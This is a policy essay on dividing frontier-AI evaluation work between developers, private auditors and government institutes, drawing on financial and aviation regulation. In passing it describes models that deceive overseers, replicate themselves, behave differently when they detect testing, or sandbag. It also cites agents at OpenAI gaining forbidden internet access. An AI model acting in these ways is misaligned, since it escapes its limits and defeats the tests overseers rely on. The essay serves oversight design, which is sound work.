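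The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for such risks. The treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main financial regulators. Its research office can demand data from financial companies. If two-thirds of the voting members agree, including the treasury secretary, the council can also place a large company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

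The council used this power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. It had some effect on GE Capital, which sold more than half of its assets before the council released it in 2016, although its parent company also had commercial reasons to shrink it. MetLife sued, and a federal judge overturned its designation in March 2016, finding that the council had departed from its own guidance and had not considered the cost to the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left none of the four under the special supervision.

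The council addressed a gap very similar to the one in AI. It gave regulators who each saw only part of the system a regular place to compare what they saw and a legal duty to look at the whole. An AI council could decide which regulator should respond when UK AISI or CAISI reports a dangerous capability, so that the response doesn't depend on a minister writing a letter.

But the financial council could place a risky company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which already had examiners, legal powers and its own income. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI, so a council that identified a dangerous developer would have nobody to refer it to unless Congress created something like the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary and funded the staff. The financial council was also slow, taking about 17 months to designate MetLife after beginning the final stage of its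 review. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. As chair, the treasury secretary has a veto, so the council's willingness to act can change with the administration.

### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so for decades it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the checking on its behalf. Under rules from 2005, it authorises a company such as Boeing to select and manage these representatives, who act for the FAA but remain employees of the company.

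Delegation let the FAA use expertise it could not afford to hire, and commercial flying became extremely safe. No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled U.S. airline between February 2009 and April 2018. Delegation can't explain all of the improvement, since airlines, pilots and air-traffic controllers also got better, but it was evidently compatible with a very good safety record.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

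In September 2020, the House transportation committee's final report found that people inside Boeing had known more than the FAA. In a simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

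AI developers have the same advantages and conflict of interest when they test their own models. Something similar to the simulator test happened at OpenAI, where an internal team noticed the agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the company's leaders understood how serious it was.

Boeing was under more outside control than AI developers in the United States are. Its representatives exercised authority that belonged to the FAA, which could take it back. The agency grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and made Boeing fix it. When a developer approves its own AI model, it isn't using authority delegated by an agency, and no agency has a standing power to withdraw that authority. Aviation engineers could also rely on established standards and decades of accident investigations. AI evaluators face the further problem that a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it detects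 that it is being tested.

Congress kept delegation after the crashes but changed its terms. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual representatives, barred companies from pressuring them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also restricted delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. A government could similarly let frontier model developers repeat familiar tests while its own experts examine any new ability first. But the FAA can divide the work this way because it employs some engineers who understand the new features, and an AI regulator would need enough experts of its own to do the same.

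## Criteria for assigning an evaluation to an institution

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made the FAA's authority to delegate depend on how critical a design feature is. Several groups of researchers have proposed similar rules for dividing up AI evaluations. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposed an early one, which gives primary responsibility for each kind of evaluation to whoever is best placed to do it. Developers would test their own systems because they know them best, and companies that build applications could study the wider effects because they have data on how people use those applications.

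Under that rule, developers would do most of the testing for deception, replication, situational awareness and cyber-offence. They would have a conflict of interest in each case, so later proposals weigh an evaluator's knowledge against its independence.

### Nine industries and three steps

The most detailed proposal comes from Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They rated each as high, medium or low on seven factors, using a stand-in measure for each:

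- uncertainty about the risks (the length of the relevant technical standards, and how many are unfinished);
- possible harm to outsiders (the British government's National Risk Register);
- the cost of verifying a company's claims (how invasive the tests are);
- the sensitivity of the information (official secrecy rules);
- how specialised the auditors' skills are (salaries);
- market concentration (a standard index that rises when a few firms dominate);
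- public attention (the number of Google News results).

In its three steps, the study uses the first four factors to measure how critical an audit is. In the averages below, low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3. The last column shows how many of three jobs (developing the methods, collecting evidence and judging it) public bodies do, often with help from others.

| What auditors check | Criticality | All seven factors | Jobs public bodies do |
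|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.5 | 2.6 | Three |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 2.5 | 2.4 | Three |
| Medical software | 2.3 | 2.3 | Three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 1.8 | 2.0 | Three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.8 | 1.9 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 2.0 | 1.9 | One |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 1.6 | One |
| Accounts of listed companies | 1.5 | 1.4 | One |
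| Radio devices | 1.8 | 1.4 | One |
| Advanced AI | 1.5–3.0 | 1.7–2.9 | Undecided |

Public bodies generally do more of the auditing where the scores are higher. Criticality doesn't explain everything, since power grids score higher on it than online platforms, yet public bodies do less of the auditing for grids. The platforms' market is more concentrated, and they get far more public attention.

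Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, meaning a public body or a private auditor that a public body appoints. A developer should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of audits favours private firms, provided that they don't need sensitive information.
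3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should participate directly in evaluations that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. The testing team might combine officials, outside experts appointed by the government and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors, supervised by a public body, could run standardised black-box benchmarks and check a company's governance and most of its security.

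The paper estimates that this might take hundreds of public staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, if AI remains critical and a few companies dominate it. It also reports estimates from 11 experts at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. For a single model, they expected four demanding kinds of test, including one for replication and deception, to each take 10 to 100 people for a month. They expected judging the results to take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

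That adds up to between 43 and 420 months of work per model. A public body that did all this for ten models a year would need roughly 36 to 350 full-time staff. CAISI has about 30 people, fewer than the low estimate, while UK AISI has about a hundred technical experts, well within the range.

### Few cases and rough measures

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven factors, and some of the measures are very rough. For example, a search for nuclear cybersecurity returned 43 million news results and one for power-grid cybersecurity returned 50,000, but the difference in public concern is unlikely to be that large.

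The staffing comparison is just as fragile. Stein and colleagues scaled each regulator's staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. American nuclear regulators have only about 40 people on cybersecurity audits, but because that market is so small, the scaled figure is 1,250–2,000. They acknowledge that an industry's revenue may not track its need for audits. The experts' estimates are more useful because they are based on the work involved, though they date from early 2024 and vary tenfold.

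A bigger limitation is that the study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime will be effective if its auditors' characteristics suit the industry's conditions. Aviation shows why that assumption is risky, since it scores near the top for public involvement and regulators still certified the 737 MAX.

The scores also can't establish how critical AI is. Depending on the scenario, AI is as critical as company accounts or more critical than any industry in the study. The three steps are therefore best used as questions to ask in order. People who disagree about the danger will get different answers, but they can at least see where they disagree.

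### Who should design the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to test design alone. A government institute could design the test itself, design it with contractors, pay outsiders to design it independently, or leave the design to the AI developer. The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these options, but the main list has eight headings.

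| Criteria about the risk | Criteria about the method |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger, such as virology | Skill with the method, such as work on a model's internals |
| Need for secret information | Access to the model |
| Urgency | Cost |
| An incentive to prevent the harm | How easily others can verify that the test works |

The criteria are applied in two steps. A decision-maker first identifies everyone capable of designing the test, then picks the most suitable of them based on speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the decision-maker should ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

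The memo's examples show that the choice of evaluator can depend as much on the test method as on the danger. The memo recommends that government institutes themselves design a test for detailed bioweapon instructions if it requires white-box access and possibly classified information. For black-box tests of cyber misuse and trials of whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, it recommends that the institutes fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to design some tests that others can verify.

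The steps come in a different order from Stein and colleagues', which could change the result. Suppose a developer refuses to give outsiders access to a model's internals. If the government first asks who is capable of running the test, only the developer qualifies. If it first asks how critical the test is, it may conclude that it needs an independent tester and must obtain the access. Thurnherr and colleagues partly avoid the problem by suggesting that governments could require developers to share access, or negotiate it on behalf of outside evaluators.

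An institution's ability to evaluate AI also depends partly on earlier decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that access to models, legal protection and institutional legitimacy are unevenly distributed among possible evaluators. Developers decide who gets access, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. A rule that favours today's most capable institutions would therefore tend to favour the evaluators that developers have already chosen.

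Thurnherr and colleagues don't weight the criteria, and say that they don't intend the framework as an algorithm. That is sensible given how little anyone knows about some of the risks, but it means two officials could apply the framework honestly and choose different designers.

### Public testers or private ones

Brundage and colleagues differ from Stein and colleagues on who should do most of the work. They want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", so that it keeps pace with AI and no single institution controls it.

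The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, including their governance and security, which Stein and colleagues would also mostly leave to private firms. They disagree mainly over deep tests of the most dangerous abilities. The proposals also aren't fully independent, because Robert Trager co-wrote both papers and the memo on designing tests, although Brundage and colleagues note that they don't all necessarily endorse every claim in their paper.

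The argument about pace is strongest for designing tests. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that governments tend to be cautious with public money, while start-ups take risks on projects that may fail. Developing a new method for detecting sandbagging is one such risk. The argument is weaker for running tests, since UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need sustained access to confidential information. Getting that access is at least as much of a problem for private auditors as for governments, because private auditors can't pass a law requiring it.

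*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private evaluators deep access by embedding them in a developer. They would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models are aligned, and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The information they use would stay under the developer's security controls. This weakens the case for using public bodies for tests that involve commercial secrets, though the proposal does little to help with tests that require government secrets.

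The argument against concentrated power applies mainly to judging results and acting on them. An official who controls both can hide an inconvenient finding or restrict a model for political reasons. But spreading the work among private evaluators helps only if they think differently from one another, because evaluators who think alike could all miss the same problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that many evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with developers' staff.

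A private evaluator that a public body selects and pays may be the best compromise for many deep tests. The developer can't pick a lenient evaluator, and the government doesn't have to employ every specialist. However, Stein and colleagues note that public tendering is inflexible, and that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest, for example from consulting work.

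### Separating the jobs

Choosing between public and private evaluators is easier when different institutions can do different jobs. The LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes generating facts about a model from analysing the evidence. It suggests that no single organisation should do both, since the skills are probably very different. An engineer who can make an agent break into a simulated network may not be good at judging what the result means for a company's safety case.

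Kalkar and colleagues go further, with four principles for independent verification:

- An evaluator's findings are evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them.
- Lawmakers and standards bodies set the rules but don't carry out evaluations.
- Evaluators don't police themselves, so another body licenses them and checks their work.
- Developers pay for evaluations through a compulsory shared fund, whose administrator chooses the evaluator.

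These principles would remove most of the conflicts of interest in current practice, but they would also require a good deal of new administration. The paper describes the roles of 15 kinds of participant, and several of the bodies it relies on don't yet exist, including the fund's administrator and the body that would license evaluators.

States have begun to build parts of such a system. In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require developers to use them. An Illinois law adopted in July requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year, starting in 2028. It doesn't specify which official body, if any, will approve the auditors.

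### The steps applied to the four capabilities

Deception scores high on criticality if a model that deceives its overseers could cause severe harm. The risk is very uncertain, and verifying a developer's claims may require white-box access. Few people have the skills to test for deception, and many of them work for developers or small organisations such as Apollo Research. Under the three steps, a government institute would therefore appoint specialists to do the evaluation. The institute needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work.

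Replication is similar, except that UK AISI already has a suite of tests and the staff to run them. A government institute could do more of the work itself, with help from banks and cloud providers on how they detect fraud.

The steps do not work well for situational awareness. It would look harmless on the study's measures, but it should be rated as critical as the most critical test it could make unreliable. The developer has to supply records of real use, but an independent evaluator should choose the sample, because the developer could otherwise leave out unfavorable cases.

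Cyber-offence involves the most sensitive information, but uplift trials and simpler tests mostly don't require it. Contractors could run large numbers of these, leaving the security agencies to concentrate on real attackers and weaknesses.

The table assumes high criticality and a reasonably trustworthy government. A dagger (†) marks inferences from the three steps and the earlier evidence. Unmarked entries follow Stein and colleagues or, for the design of cyber tests, Thurnherr and colleagues.

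| Capability | Design | Evidence | Judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Any qualified evaluator, including the developer | Specialists appointed by a government institute, with white-box access | The institute, after a separate team repeats a sample† | The developer fixes or withholds the model; a regulator can compel it† |
| Replication | Any qualified evaluator, with advice from banks and cloud providers† | A government institute or its appointees | The institute | As for deception, plus limits on the model's network access† |
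| Situational and evaluation awareness | Researchers who study models' internals† | An independent evaluator, using records from the developer† | Whoever judges the test that awareness might spoil† | Evaluators lower their confidence in that test or repeat it† |
| Cyber-offence uplift | Outside groups with public funding; developers, if others can verify the test; a security agency for classified tasks† | A government institute for sensitive tests; contractors for uplift trials and routine tasks† | The institute and the security agency together† | A regulator decides on release; sector regulators tell firms to strengthen their defences† |

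Every entry in the last column is an inference, partly because Stein and colleagues do not cover what happens after an audit. In practice, that column is also the hardest to fill because neither Britain nor the United States has a regulator for frontier models.

### When the answer changes

Someone who thinks the risks are much lower would place AI near the bottom of Stein and colleagues' range. Public bodies would then write the rules, as they do for company accounts, and private evaluators would gather and judge most of the evidence on deception and replication. The government might still want a small team for classified cyber tests. It should probably also keep a few people working on the other capabilities, because without them it would be slow to notice that it had underestimated the risk.

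Standardising tests would also shift work to private firms. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries they studied, including aviation and medical software, public bodies learned enough from years of access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines and pass some of the auditing to private firms. Tests of AI on single cyber tasks could soon move to private firms too, because software can score them.

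Tests for deception are harder to standardise, because a model may recognise a familiar scenario. Evaluators could instead agree on the number of runs, the elicitation method and the statistics, and keep changing the scenarios. A private firm could follow this procedure, but it would still need people who can invent convincing scenarios.

Distrust of the government is a bigger problem for judging results and acting on them than for gathering evidence. A government that might suppress a finding could still pay for tests if the evaluators had a legal right to publish their conclusions. An institute in another country could repeat the most important tests if developers gave it access. Classified cyber tests would still be difficult to verify, because only people with security clearance could check them fully.

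People who distrust both the government and the developers have fewer options. A compulsory fund with an independent administrator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would suit them best, but creating one would require legislation, and therefore some cooperation from the government.

### Duplication, gaps and shifting blame

Dividing the work can lead several bodies to do the same job. By 2028, an American developer could need an auditor under the White House Accord, an annual audit under the Illinois law and outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also need an assessment every six months. Each review could require separate access to the model and its own version of the same tests.

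Governments could avoid much repeated testing by accepting shared evidence. One evaluator would run the test, and each authority would apply its own standard to the result. Some tests, especially those for deception, are worth repeating, but the repetition should be deliberate.

Gaps are harder to notice than duplication, because a missing evaluation produces no report. A gap could open if evaluations focused too heavily on particular uses. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the need for independent verification depends on how an organisation uses a model, and that a finding about one use should not automatically transfer to another. This is sound advice for a hiring tool or a tutoring app, but a school's evaluator would have no reason to test whether the model can replicate itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only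 if someone has audited the model too.

Warnings can also get lost when work passes from one evaluator or institution to the next. If a warning had to pass through three handovers, from designer to tester to judge to regulator, and each had an independent 10% chance of losing it, about 27% of warnings would not reach the regulator. Warnings can also get lost within a single company, as happened at OpenAI before it discovered the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues therefore want embedded evaluators to have a clear way to escalate what they find.

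Divided responsibility also makes it easier to blame someone else. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside supplier for data from its algorithmic system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which hampered later audits. With frontier models, a developer could say that it had passed the agreed tests, the evaluator that it had tested only what its contract covered, and the regulator that nobody had told it about a problem.

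Kalkar and colleagues want "too little evidence to reach a conclusion" to count as a valid result, so that a company can't pass an evaluation by withholding information. The evaluator's report should identify what was missing and who held it. Kalkar and colleagues would also let several evaluators work together, but only if one lead organisation remains accountable for the whole evaluation.

The same rule could apply to all four jobs. Each evaluation would have one named owner, even if others designed or ran the test. The owner would have to send any serious finding to a named official by a fixed date, and the official would have to reply in writing, even if they decide to do nothing.
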